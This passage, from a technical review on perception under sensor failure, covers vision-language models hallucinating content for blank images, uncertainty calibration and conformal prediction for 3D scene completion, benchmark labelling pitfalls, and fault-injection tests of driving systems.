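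A second classifier, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 71% to 97%. However, the researchers had labelled an answer as mirage-like if removing the image barely changed it. Similar answers probably produce similar activations, so these results may reflect little more than how the labels were defined. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis.

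#### Nine models and a black image

A black picture is closer to a failed camera than a missing attachment is. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine openly available models 1,000 questions each, first with the real image and then with a black one of the same size. They also tried an unrelated image that contained none of the objects in the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the real image, and how often each model invented content with the other two:

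| Model | Correct, real image | Invented, black image | Invented, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1 | 4.7 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 45.8 | 15.1 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69.9 | 45.8 | 37.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 69.0 | 76.6 | 32.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 68.1 | 14.2 | 37.8 |
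| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 | 54.2 |

A model's accuracy with real images is a poor predictor of what it does without an image. Molmo2-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ by less than a point in the first column and by more than 50 points in the second.

Hong and Quan sorted the 9,000 results for black images into four groups. They first measured how much more probable statements such as "The image is completely black" became when the image was black, and then how much the model's predicted words changed. In 47.8% of cases both measures were high and the model refused to answer or pointed out the problem. In 28.1% both were high but the model invented an answer anyway. In 18.6% the first measure was high but the predicted words hardly changed, and in 5.6% the first measure was low.

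The 28.1% is therefore not the overall rate of invention, because the models also invented most of their answers in the two smaller groups. Averaged over the nine models, the rate was about 47%. (Earlier versions of the paper put the 28.1% group at 75.9%, because the test had counted many explicit refusals as inventions. Hong and Quan have withdrawn that figure.)

Failure to register the black image rarely explains the invented answers. In all nine models, a simple classifier could use the internal activations to tell black images from real ones with at least 99% accuracy. Two people also read a sample of the responses. They agreed on 25 from the 28.1% group, and 20 of those gave the reader no sign that anything was wrong, even though evidence of the loss was available inside the model. Hong and Quan note that the classifier doesn't show whether the model uses that evidence.

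Hong and Quan also report that larger models of the same generation invent answers more often, but their figures support this only in part. The 28.1% group grows with model size in both families. But the overall rate of invented answers to a black image rises from 45.8% to 76.4% between the small and large Llama models and falls from 45.8% to 40.4% between the Qwen2.5 ones. The clearest improvement came with a new generation, Qwen3-VL, and they tentatively credit it to changes in the later stages of that model's training.

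#### Teaching a model to decline

Processing can't recover a missing image, so the useful response is to say that it's missing. One option is to add a separate check. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, frozen network to compare the question with the image, and withholds the answer if the two don't match. Across 14 models, this cut the mirage rate from 57.3–75.0% to 7.5%, although the check sorted related, unrelated and blank images correctly only 83.5% of the time.

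Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models on each question paired in turn with its real image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind. The models had to answer when shown the real image and decline in the other three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten models, mirage rates fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The automatic judge tended to count more mirages than human readers did, so the true rates are probably lower.

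As a side effect, the models also declined more questions about good images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average over four runs, and one run of another model reached 44.3%. The designer of a sensor check faces the same trade-off when setting the threshold for a failure.

The improvement also depended on which kinds of failure the training included. When trained only on real and black images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B stopped inventing answers to black images altogether, but it still answered 91.6% of questions about a wrong image of the right kind as if the image were correct. Even with all four kinds in training, the average rate of such answers over four runs was 0.4% for black images and 24.4% for these wrong ones. A frozen camera frame is a wrong image of the right kind, because it shows a real street at an earlier moment.

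## Estimating the uncertainty of a completed scene

A moving car has to act even when a camera fails and leaves part of the scene unobserved, whereas a vision-language model can decline to answer a question about a missing image. The car's planner therefore needs to know how far to trust each part of the completed scene. In the blind-region example, it needs the 1.6% chance of a pedestrian as well as the most likely completion, an empty road. Some fusion models learn reliability weights, but these control how much each sensor contributes to the features and do not estimate how likely the final labels are to be right.

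### Too little training or too little evidence

A model's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for instance because its training data contained few motorcyclists, and more training data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the observations themselves, which may be noisy or may fit several different scenes. *VoxSAOR* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes uncertainty from occlusion and ambiguous depth as aleatoric, and points out that improving the model will not necessarily remove this uncertainty.

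Suppose a network estimates the chance of a pedestrian in the blind region from training moments with the same sensor readings. After 1,000 such moments, its estimate might be 1.6%, give or take 0.4 points. After 100,000, it would be 1.6%, give or take 0.04 points. The extra data have removed most of the epistemic uncertainty, but the estimate still doesn't show whether anyone is there now. Only a new measurement can determine that, for example from another sensor or from the same car a few metres further on.

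A missing sensor increases aleatoric uncertainty because the remaining readings fit more possible scenes. It also increases epistemic uncertainty if the model rarely or never trained without that sensor, since the input is now unfamiliar. These two effects roughly match the earlier distinction between accuracy lost because information is missing and accuracy lost because of how the model was trained. Hiding sensors during training can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

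One way to tell whether uncertainty comes from ambiguous evidence or from a gap in what a network learned is to train several networks separately and compare their answers, a method called a deep ensemble. If five networks all give a voxel a 50% chance of being occupied, the evidence is probably ambiguous. If two give it 5% and three give it 80%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement suggests a gap in learning. Heidrich, Beemelmanns and colleagues (2025) caution in *OCCUQ* that in many cases the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated.

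### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the voxels it labels with 80% confidence, 80% should have the correct label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RELIOCC*, measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels, and average the gaps:

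ECE = sum over bins of (voxels in the bin / all voxels) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 1,000 voxels in three bins:

| Average confidence | Voxels | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 97% | 1 point | 0.7 |
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 60% | 100 | 30% | 30 points | 3.0 |

The ECE is 5.7%. The model is overconfident in every bin, and by far the most in the bin where it is least confident.

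A low ECE can be misleading, especially for completed scenes. Suppose we add 9,000 voxels of open air, which the model labels as free with 99% confidence and gets right 99% of the time. The ECE falls to 0.57%, although the predictions for the first 1,000 voxels haven't changed. Duan and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the ECE separately for empty and non-empty voxels and averaging the two. This is probably the main reason they report an ECE of 23% for SGN, a camera-based completion model, while the ReliOcc paper reports less than 6% for the same model.

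Calibration errors in different regions can also cancel out. Suppose a model labels 1,000 voxels with 80% confidence each, 900 in the observed region and 100 in the completed region. If 85% of the observed voxels and 35% of the completed voxels are labeled correctly, overall accuracy is 80%, which matches the model's confidence. Yet the model is badly overconfident about the space that no sensor measured. Detecting this requires scoring the completed region separately.

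A calibrated model may still be useless if it can't distinguish dangerous streets from safe ones. For example, a model that always gave the blind region a 2% chance of containing a pedestrian could be well calibrated over many streets. Wang and colleagues therefore also use the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They discard the least confident predictions first and track how quickly the errors disappear. A model scores 0% if its confidence is random and 100% if it would discard every wrong answer before any right one. The five camera-based models they tested scored between 39% and 45% on class labels.

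### ReliOcc

Wang and colleagues first tested ten existing completion models on SemanticKITTI. The ECE for class labels was 0.8% to 2.9% for the five LiDAR models and 5.7% to 7.2% for the five camera models. The camera models had become more accurate over the years, but their calibration had hardly improved.

ReliOcc adds a small network that predicts an uncertainty σ for each voxel. During training, it adds random noise in proportion to σ to the model's class scores before computing the loss. Noise does the most harm where the model would otherwise be clearly right, so training should push σ down there and let it stay higher where the features are ambiguous. A second objective blends the features of two randomly paired voxels in proportions set by their σ values, so that the network also learns which is less certain. After training, the model runs as before without using σ, and the benefit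 is in its class probabilities.

For VoxFormer, ReliOcc cut the ECE from 5.90% to 2.84% and left accuracy almost unchanged. For SGN the ECE fell from 5.69% to 3.75%.

These gains look smaller next to temperature scaling, an older method that divides all the class scores by one constant, *T*, fitted after training. If the raw score for "free" is 4 higher than the score for "occupied", the model's confidence is 98%. With *T* = 2, the difference is 2 and the confidence is 88%, but the label stays the same. Temperature scaling alone brought VoxFormer's ECE down to 2.61%. A version of ReliOcc that adjusts *T* for each voxel according to σ reached 2.05%. ReliOcc's clearer advantage is in separating right from wrong answers. Temperature scaling lowered the rejection ratio for predicting whether a voxel is occupied from 36.6% to 33.6%, while this version of ReliOcc raised it to 44.3%.

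The researchers also simulated a sensor failure by dropping frames from the input, and ReliOcc stayed better calibrated than plain SGN. They measured calibration over the whole scene, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the model was in the space it had to infer.

### OCCUQ

OCCUQ estimates how unfamiliar each voxel's features are. Heidrich and colleagues started from SurroundOcc, the camera-based model that M²-Occ also builds on, and replaced its last layers with ones designed to keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. They then ran the trained model over its training data, collected up to 200 million feature vectors per class, and fitted a 32-dimensional Gaussian to each of the 17 classes, including empty space.

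When the model runs, it computes where a voxel's features fall on these curves. In a simplified example with one feature, one class, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a value of 0.5 has about 2,600 times the density of a value of 4. Low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The method measures aleatoric uncertainty by the spread of the class probabilities, which the researchers consider reliable only when the density is high.

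The OCCUQ evaluation used nuScenes scenes with five kinds of simulated corruption, including fog, snow and missing cameras, each at three levels of severity. Each method was scored on how often it gave a corrupted scene a higher uncertainty than a clean one, where guessing gives 50%. OCCUQ scored 80.2%, an ensemble of five networks 69.6%, and the spread of the plain model's class probabilities 54.1%. OCCUQ takes 0.45 seconds per moment, compared with 0.42 for the plain model and 2.11 for the ensemble.

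However, this shows only that the method can detect that something is wrong somewhere in the scene. In the test that most resembles a missing view, which corrupted only the front camera and evaluated uncertainty by region, the method scored 57.8%. That is better than the other methods, but barely better than guessing.

OCCUQ also uses the uncertainty to adjust the temperature for each sample. On corrupted scenes, the ECE was 6.5% for the plain model, 3.5% with a fixed temperature and 1.7% with the adjusted one. The five-network ensemble did equally well with the same adjustment. The model's mIoU still fell from 21.0 on clean scenes to 14.1 on corrupted ones. OCCUQ reports the ECE only as an average over all five corruptions, with no figure for missing cameras alone.

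Feature density may also be a poor measure of uncertainty in reconstructed data. The more closely the features rebuilt by M²-Occ's decoder resemble those from a working camera, the lower their estimated epistemic uncertainty will be, even though no sensor observed that region. Modality dropout would have a similar effect, because it trains the model on inputs with missing sensors. In both cases, the class probabilities would have to reflect the remaining uncertainty.

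### VoxSAOR

VoxSAOR (Duan et al., November 2026) deals with aleatoric uncertainty. It gives each voxel a consistency score, the weighted share of its 26 neighbours that have the same label as it in the training data. The six neighbours that share a face with it count 1 each, the twelve that share only an edge count 0.1, and the eight that share a corner count 0.3. If the nine neighbours on one side belong to another class, the score is 7.0/9.6, or 0.73.

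For each class, the method pairs the lowest-scoring voxels with nearby high-scoring ones and records how their features differ. During training, it adds noise to the model's features, with a mean and spread similar to those of the recorded differences. It uses two noise strengths and trains a separate prediction head on each. At inference, it adds no noise and averages the two heads' probabilities.

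The effect on calibration depended on the underlying model. The ECE fell from 22.1% to 19.7% with CGFormer, but barely changed with VoxDet (16.26% to 16.21%) or SGN (23.1% to 23.0%). A third prediction head lowered VoxDet's ECE further, to 15.6%, but it also lowered the mIoU from 19.2 to 18.8, and the researchers kept two heads.

It is doubtful whether VoxSAOR's noise represents occlusion, because a voxel on the edge of a fully visible kerb gets a low consistency score while one deep inside a hidden building gets a high score. The method also keeps only voxels whose label matches what the image shows at the corresponding pixel. This probably excludes many hidden voxels, since the pixel for a patch of road behind a van shows the van. Duan and colleagues did not test the method with a missing sensor.

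None of the three papers reports calibration for completed space when a sensor is entirely missing. Measuring it on nuScenes would be fairly simple. A researcher could remove the front camera and calculate the ECE for only the voxels in the 40-degree gap, since the labels there come from LiDAR.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't need the model's own probabilities to be right. It measures the model's errors on a set of calibration cases, then enlarges each new prediction by enough to cover most errors of that size. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, used it on a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms full of chairs. A pretrained detector draws a 3D box around each chair, and the method makes the boxes bigger:

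1. Collect calibration rooms similar to those where the robot will work. Dixit and colleagues simulated 400, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs.
2. Give each room a score, which is the smallest distance by which the boxes must grow on every side to enclose all the chairs the robot can see.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For *N* rooms and an allowed failure rate ε, take the score at position (*N* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This is the quantile.
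4. In each new room, enlarge every box by that amount.

With 19 calibration rooms and a target of 85%, the threshold is the 17th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.85 = 17. If the four largest scores are 0.65, 0.70, 0.85 and 1.20 metres, the 17th smallest is 0.70, so every box grows by 0.70 metres on each side.

This works because the new room is the same kind of room as the other 19, so it is equally likely to land in any position when all 20 are ranked by score. In 17 of those positions its score is at most 0.70, so the enlarged boxes enclose all its visible chairs with a probability of at least 17/20, or 85%.

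Dixit and colleagues used a margin of 0.73 metres, which turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle two metres wide. The margin is this large partly because each room's score comes from the worst of 2,000 robot positions. When they used the average over positions instead, the margin was only 0.02 metres, but the robot hit a chair in half of 30 real rooms. With the larger margin it was safe in 90% of them, against a target of 85%. The robot could still get through because it treats only the space where successive boxes overlap as occupied, so the obstacles shrink as it sees them from more angles.

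*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to objects that are about to move, such as a loose ceiling fixture above a simulated robot's path. A vision-language model predicts the event, and the system calculates where the object will be. The calibration set has 1,000 complete trajectories. Each trajectory's score is its largest position error over all the listed objects and times, after each error is divided by a scale that depends on how far ahead the prediction was. At a 95% target, the quantile is the 951st smallest score.

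If that score is 1.2 and the scale two seconds ahead is 0.5 metres, the calibrated margin is 0.6 metres. If the object has a radius of 0.3 metres and the system's alternative versions of the event differ from their average position by up to 0.1 metres, the robot treats a circle with a radius of 1 metre as occupied.

A missing prediction counts as an infinite error. If 50 of the 1,000 calibration trajectories had a missing prediction, the 951st score would be infinite and the system would have to treat all space as occupied. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, because the system never treats space as empty just because a prediction is missing.

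The tests provide little evidence that the margin itself matters. The robot was safe in 149 of 150 simulated episodes with it and in 148 without it.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies on average over exchangeable cases, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new one would not change any probabilities. In Kim and colleagues' system, the predicted region contains the listed objects at all the listed times in at least 95% of such trajectories. The basic guarantee also averages over which calibration cases were drawn, and an unlucky draw could give too small a margin. Dixit and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by choosing a stricter quantile, so that with 99% probability over the draw of calibration rooms, the boxes will enclose the visible chairs in at least 85% of new rooms.

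Neither version guarantees 95% or 85% in the robot's current scene. A system could be right in 97% of scenes when all its sensors work but only 57% when a camera has failed. If a camera fails in 5% of scenes, the system is still right in 95% of scenes overall.

Dixit and colleagues leave hidden chairs out of their scores and rely on the planner to stay in space the robot has observed to be free. Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers only objects on a list drawn up beforehand. Neither method covers completed space, where the problem is an object that no sensor detected.

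Dixit and colleagues outline, but don't test, an extension to scene completion. A completion network gives each voxel a probability of being occupied, and the planner treats every voxel above some threshold as full. Lowering the threshold enlarges the occupied region, which has the same effect as enlarging the boxes. Calibration would set the threshold so that the region contains every real obstacle in, say, 95% of scenes.

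In the pedestrian example, conformal prediction can keep the system from being too confident on average, but it can't show where the pedestrian is. Always treating the blind region as free is right about 98% of the time, so it meets a 95% target while missing every pedestrian. With a 99% target, the calibration has to cover some pedestrians, but the model gives every position in the region much the same low probability, so the only way to cover them is to treat nearly the whole region as occupied.

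### When a sensor fails

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which a sensor failure breaks if every calibration case had working cameras. The score of a case with a dead camera is then not guaranteed to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Its errors may be much larger than any in the calibration set, so the 95% coverage guarantee no longer holds.

Statisticians have studied a version of this problem in which some of a model's input variables are missing. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) found that two standard methods fell far short of their target when the most important variable was missing, and further short when others were missing too. Its remedy is to calibrate separately for each pattern of missing inputs, by deleting the same inputs from the calibration cases. For a car that has lost its front camera, engineers would delete that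 camera's images from all the calibration drives, run the model again and use the new quantile.

If failures are unrelated to the scene, calibrating a separate margin for each failure pattern mostly requires more computing time, because engineers can reuse the same drives for every pattern. A car with six cameras and a LiDAR has 127 possible failure patterns, so the engineers would run the calibration 127 more times and store 127 more margins.

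Deleting the camera data from clear-weather drives, however, doesn't reproduce the conditions of a failure caused by fog. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) therefore assumes in its proof that data go missing completely at random. It calls this a relatively strong assumption, although its method also held up in simulations without it. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for any cause of missing data. Its method fills the gaps in the calibration data with several plausible values, deletes inputs to match the new case, and reweights the calibration cases to correct for how they differ from cases where those inputs were really missing. But reweighting can only use cases that are in the calibration set, so a car would still need some recordings of real failures in fog.

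Calibrating each pattern separately requires a lot of data. At a 95% target, the quantile is infinite with fewer than 19 calibration cases. With exactly 19, the margin equals the largest error among them and could be very wide. A 99.9% target requires at least 999 cases. Covering all 127 patterns with separate recordings would therefore take at least 2,413 failures at 95% and about 127,000 at 99.9%, and more if engineers wanted separate margins for fog, glare and darkness. *Beyond Imputation* (2026), which lists sensor failure among the causes of missing inputs, warns that demanding exact validity for every pattern can make the predictions too broad to be informative.

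Calibrating separately for each pattern of missing sensors also requires the system to identify the current pattern. If the front camera freezes undetected, the car will keep using the narrow margin calibrated for a full set of working sensors.

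## How reliability is tested

### Which voxels count

A completion model's score depends heavily on which voxels the testers count. In raw LiDAR labels, a voxel that no scan reached looks the same as an empty one. If testers treat it as empty, a model that correctly places a car there loses points. Many benchmarks therefore include a visibility mask that marks which voxels to score. But a mask that excludes unobserved space also excludes most of what a completion method is meant to fill in.

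According to *PanoBench* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the mask is usually built from what the sensors observed at the moment being scored. Occ3D, a set of labels for nuScenes, provides masks of the voxels that the cameras could see. Feng and colleagues argue that this practice reduces the task to estimating depth and labelling images, because a model can score well even if its predictions behind visible surfaces are nonsense.

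A visibility mask depends on where the cameras point, not on whether the model received their images. If a tester blanks the front camera and keeps the original mask, the road ahead still counts toward the score. If the tester recomputes the mask from the five working cameras, the score leaves out most of the gap, so a model that fills it badly can still score well.

PanoBench itself uses a wider mask. It includes all of a vehicle or pedestrian if a camera saw any part of it in the current frame or a short run of earlier ones. It includes road, buildings and other things without clear outlines only where a camera saw them, except that road hidden only by vehicles counts as seen. Empty space is included along each line of sight up to the first surface.

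If a van now hides a parked car whose bonnet was visible a second ago, and that moment falls within the run of frames, all of the car's voxels count towards the score. The model therefore has to retain information about the car and complete its shape. A child who stood behind the van the whole time doesn't count. Neither does most of the air behind the van, so a model could predict nonexistent pedestrians there with little effect on its score.

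Feng and colleagues also changed the labels. In a simulated town where they knew every object's true shape, they built one set of labels from accumulated LiDAR scans, roughly as Occ3D does, and another with their own method. The Occ3D-style labels overlapped with the true vehicles at an IoU of only 5.9% and with the true pedestrians at 11.4%, while PanoBench's labels reached 59.1% and 46.0%. IoU is symmetric, so if every voxel counted, a model that predicted every vehicle perfectly would score 5.9% against the Occ3D-style labels.

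For real streets, PanoBench gets these fuller shapes from a generative model that builds a 3D object from photographs. If the photographs are too poor, it uses the shape of a similar object. The labeled far side of a parked car is therefore a completion, so a high score there partly measures agreement between two models. PanoBench's 104,000 simulated frames avoid this problem because the simulator supplies the exact geometry.

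Some benchmarks use RayIoU, which compares only the first occupied voxel along each line of sight. It catches objects predicted in front of the real surface well, but it ignores everything behind that surface. On PanoBench's KITTI-360 data, GaussianFormer has an IoU of 65.3, about twice SparseOcc's 33.3, but SparseOcc has the higher RayIoU at a tolerance of one metre, 28.1 to 21.1.

Labels can also be wrong about objects that a sensor saw clearly. *FreeOcc* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows an indoor scene whose official labels mark a window as "wall" and a chair as "floor", so a model that recognises the chair loses points.

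### When ignoring a distant car raises the score

Sparse labels can penalise correct predictions as well as blur the differences between models. *LighTROcc* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark for predicting where moving objects will be over the next two seconds. Its LiDAR labels fill 28% of the average object's 3D box within 10 metres of the car, but only 8% beyond 50 metres. A model that predicts the whole of a distant car therefore produces many voxels that count as false alarms, while a model that ignores that car misses only a few labelled voxels.

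A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's predictions for nearby objects have 300 correct voxels out of a union of 500, an IoU of 60%. There is also a distant car with a box of 1,000 voxels. The car really fills 700 of them, but the labels mark only 80. The table shows the overall IoU if the model ignores the car and if it predicts all 700 voxels correctly:

| Scoring rule | Ignores the distant car | Predicts it perfectly |
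|---|---|---|
| Sparse labels | 51.7% | 31.7% |
| Sparse labels, unlabelled voxels inside the box ignored | 51.7% | 65.5% |
| Complete labels | 25.0% | 83.3% |

Jung and colleagues tested the rule in the middle row and pointed out that it gives no credit for filling in the unobserved part of an object. In the example, a model that marked only the 80 labelled voxels would also score 65.5%. They prefer to complete the labels by placing a standard 3D shape in each annotated box, which raises the filled share beyond 50 metres from 8% to 69%. Only 2.4% of the added volume falls in space that the LiDAR measured as free.

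Jung and colleagues infer this bias from the density of the labels. They didn't train a model on each kind of label to test whether the sparse ones teach it to suppress distant objects. Still, the choice of labels affects how models rank. For objects at the present moment, SparseOcc narrowly beats the team's own model, LighTROcc, on the sparse labels with the box rule (11.9 to 11.4 IoU), but loses to it on the completed labels (18.4 to 19.8).

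Completed labels also can't include an object that has no box, so a pedestrian that neither LiDAR nor radar hit is missing from both versions.

### Averages that hide pedestrians

Suppose a completion method makes a model much better at finding road and slightly worse at finding people. In this example, the model never marks a voxel that is really empty or belongs to another class:

| Class | True voxels | Found before | Found after | Class IoU before | Class IoU after |
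|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 60% | 80% |
| Car | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Pedestrian | 40 | 20 | 14 | 50% | 35% |

The overall IoU rises from 59% to 77%, since nearly all the voxels are road. The mIoU also rises, from 53.3% to 55.0%, even though it gives each class equal weight. A paper that reported only these two scores would present the method as an improvement. M²-Occ's results with the rear camera missing show the same pattern. The average over road, pedestrians and traffic cones rises by half a point, although the scores for pedestrians and cones both fall.

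Averaging over distance causes a similar problem. In a grid that extends 50 metres in each direction, only 7% of the area lies within 15 metres of the car, yet errors there leave the least time to brake. Unless testers report results by distance, the score mostly reflects errors in the other 93%.

### Clean failures and messy ones

Most tests in the previous sections simulate a failure by blanking an image or dropping a sensor at random. These failures are easy to produce and repeat, but they are cleaner than failures such as glare, dirt, a frozen frame or a sensor knocked out of position.

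Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, tested seven camera-LiDAR systems for detecting objects, tracking them or completing depth maps. The systems date from 2019 to 2022, so their scores are out of date, but the results show that testing only with blank images can miss serious failures. MDANet, which completes depth maps, kept 58% of its normal performance with no camera image, but failed when the testers deleted only some of the pixels. Gao and colleagues suggest that the remaining pixels interfere with the LiDAR data.

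Another test was to rotate the LiDAR slightly relative to the camera. With a half-degree error around the most sensitive axis, the three object detectors kept less than half their accuracy. At two degrees, six of the seven systems scored zero in the results table, although the number given in the text is five. Newer designs may cope better, as UP-Fuse did with larger rotations on a different task.

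The closest test to a frozen frame was a delay in sensor data. When LiDAR data arrived 0.3 seconds late, the two tracking systems lost about 60% of their performance, compared with 10 to 20% when camera data was equally late. But the longest delay tested was half a second and it stayed constant, whereas a frozen frame gets older for as long as the fault lasts.

To check whether their simulated weather was realistic, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real rain or fog from clear weather, and the classifiers recognised about 98% of the simulated cases. This is evidence that the simulated fog looks more like fog than like clear air, but not that it harms a detector as much as real fog does. Benchmarks such as RoboBEV and MSC-Bench also include many messy faults, but an average over all of them can hide the one that makes a model fail.

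### Faults in a car that drives

All the tests so far are open-loop, so the model's errors don't affect its next input. In a closed-loop test, the perception output steers a car, usually in a simulator, so a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes FADE, a tool that injects faults into a complete driving system. It has 16 models of camera faults and 8 of LiDAR faults. Some represent damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a LiDAR unit knocked out of position, and others represent effects of the surroundings, such as raindrops, snow, strong light or signals from another car's LiDAR. None represents a frozen frame, and the closest to a dead camera is a lens covered by paper or a plastic bag.

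Each fault has adjustable settings, such as the length, angle and transparency of rain streaks. FADE searches for settings that make the car drive dangerously:

1. Generate 100 traffic scenarios for each fault, with other vehicles or pedestrians close enough to affect the car.
2. Run each scenario without any fault, and continue only if the car drives safely.
3. Run the same scenario with four random versions of the fault.
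4. Score each version by how much it shortens the estimated time to a collision, and by how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
5. Combine and slightly alter the best versions, as in breeding, and repeat until the top four stay the same for three generations.

A safety violation is a collision, an obstruction of other traffic, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination. The fault-free run in step 2 is the best feature of the design because it keeps FADE from attributing a violation to a fault when the car would have mishandled the scenario anyway. The search also found more violations than random settings did with the same number of tries.

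Tian and colleagues tested only one system, Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator, and repeated the experiment ten times. The violation counts below are averages and appear to be out of 100 scenarios:

| Fault | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Mist, dust and ice on the lens each caused Apollo fewer than 3 violations, but a broken lens caused 34.2. A colour shift caused 9.4 violations, all involving traffic lights. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake a green light for red and stop, and a yellowish tint made it mistake a yellow light for green and drive on.

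The team also combined faults that share a cause. Strong light that affected both sensors increased violations, which fits the idea that one sensor can make up for the other only if they don't fail together. Unexpectedly, rain on both the lens and the LiDAR caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for rain, snow or mud on the LiDAR alone. The two tests probably used different amounts of dirt, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

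The researchers then reproduced some of the failures on a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the LiDAR and shone a bright flashlight at the sensors, using cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. Between 60% and 92% of the selected violations happened again, depending on the fault. The paper calls this the "AV failure rate", but it measures how often a failure found in simulation also occurs on the vehicle. The researchers didn't repeat the scenarios that had been safe in simulation, so the experiment can't show how many real failures the simulator misses.

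FADE's counts are also not accident rates, because the search looks for the worst settings of each fault without estimating how often they occur, and a blocked vehicle counts as much as a collision.

### Driving scores with damaged sensors

In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (August 2026), Tao, Jin and colleagues compare fusion methods under sensor damage in a simulator. They test a network that plans a path directly from sensor data. Their method, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each patch of camera and LiDAR data is and reduces the influence of unreliable patches before fusion, much as UP-Fuse does for cameras. It learns from artificially damaged data in which the damaged areas are labeled.

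The test uses Longest6, a set of 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres in the CARLA simulator. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. If a car completes 90% of a route and its violations have cut the infraction score to 0.5, it gets 45. The table shows the average driving scores:

| Damaged sensor | Model with only that sensor | Fusion with equal weights | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
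|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.4 | 14.7 | 32.1 | 42.6 |
| LiDAR | 16.8 | 16.2 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Both | not applicable | 10.8 | 24.5 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF has the highest score in every row. Scores vary by 5 to 7 points across three runs, so the 8.5-point lead over TransFuser with a damaged LiDAR is less certain than the 13.7-point lead with both sensors damaged.

The effect of a sensor fault is harder to determine because Tao and colleagues report no scores for undamaged sensors. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF completes 91% of the route on average, but its infraction score is 0.51. Some of those infractions might also occur with an undamaged camera.

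The single-sensor models drove only with their own sensor damaged, so there is no score for a LiDAR-only model when the camera fails, though a car could switch to one in that case. The paper says that the baselines used the same training data as VG-SAF, but not whether they were also trained with the artificial damage. If they weren't, some of VG-SAF's lead comes from its training and not from its way of weighting patches.

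The tests used the same 13 fault types that VG-SAF was trained on, although the routes were new and some faults were more severe. Each fault lasted the whole route, so the tests never included a sensor failing at speed. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot tell good patches from bad when a signal is lost completely, and suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback.

### Whether accuracy loss predicts driving failure

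If a fall in accuracy reliably led to worse driving, open-loop tests would be enough, and they are much cheaper. Two of these studies allow a rough check, because Tian and colleagues also fed Apollo the kinds of damage from the benchmark by Gao and colleagues. The table compares the share of accuracy that Gao and colleagues' seven systems kept with the number of violations by Apollo:

| Damage | Accuracy kept, seven systems | Violations by Apollo |
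|---|---|---|
| Fog | 29% | 0.3 |
| Rain | 72% | 25.8 |
| Camera noise | 74% | 18.6 |
| Darkness | 83% | 0.4 |
| LiDAR noise, all points moved slightly | 88% | 41.1 |
| LiDAR noise, some points moved | 94% | 60.5 |
| Excess brightness | 96% | 9.6 |

The violations don't fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as they would if accuracy predicted driving. The fog result is doubtful, because dirt on the LiDAR caused so many violations that the simulated fog may have been too thin. The LiDAR noise result is harder to dismiss, because the noise barely affected the seven systems but made Apollo drive badly in about half of the scenarios.

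This comparison is between different systems with different levels of damage, so it doesn't prove that accuracy is useless. Apollo relies directly on LiDAR points to avoid obstacles, which may be why small errors in them matter so much. Apollo's driving results match the broad pattern in the open-loop tests, where LiDAR faults do more harm than camera faults. But TransFuser drove slightly worse with a damaged camera than with a damaged LiDAR, so the pattern depends on the system.

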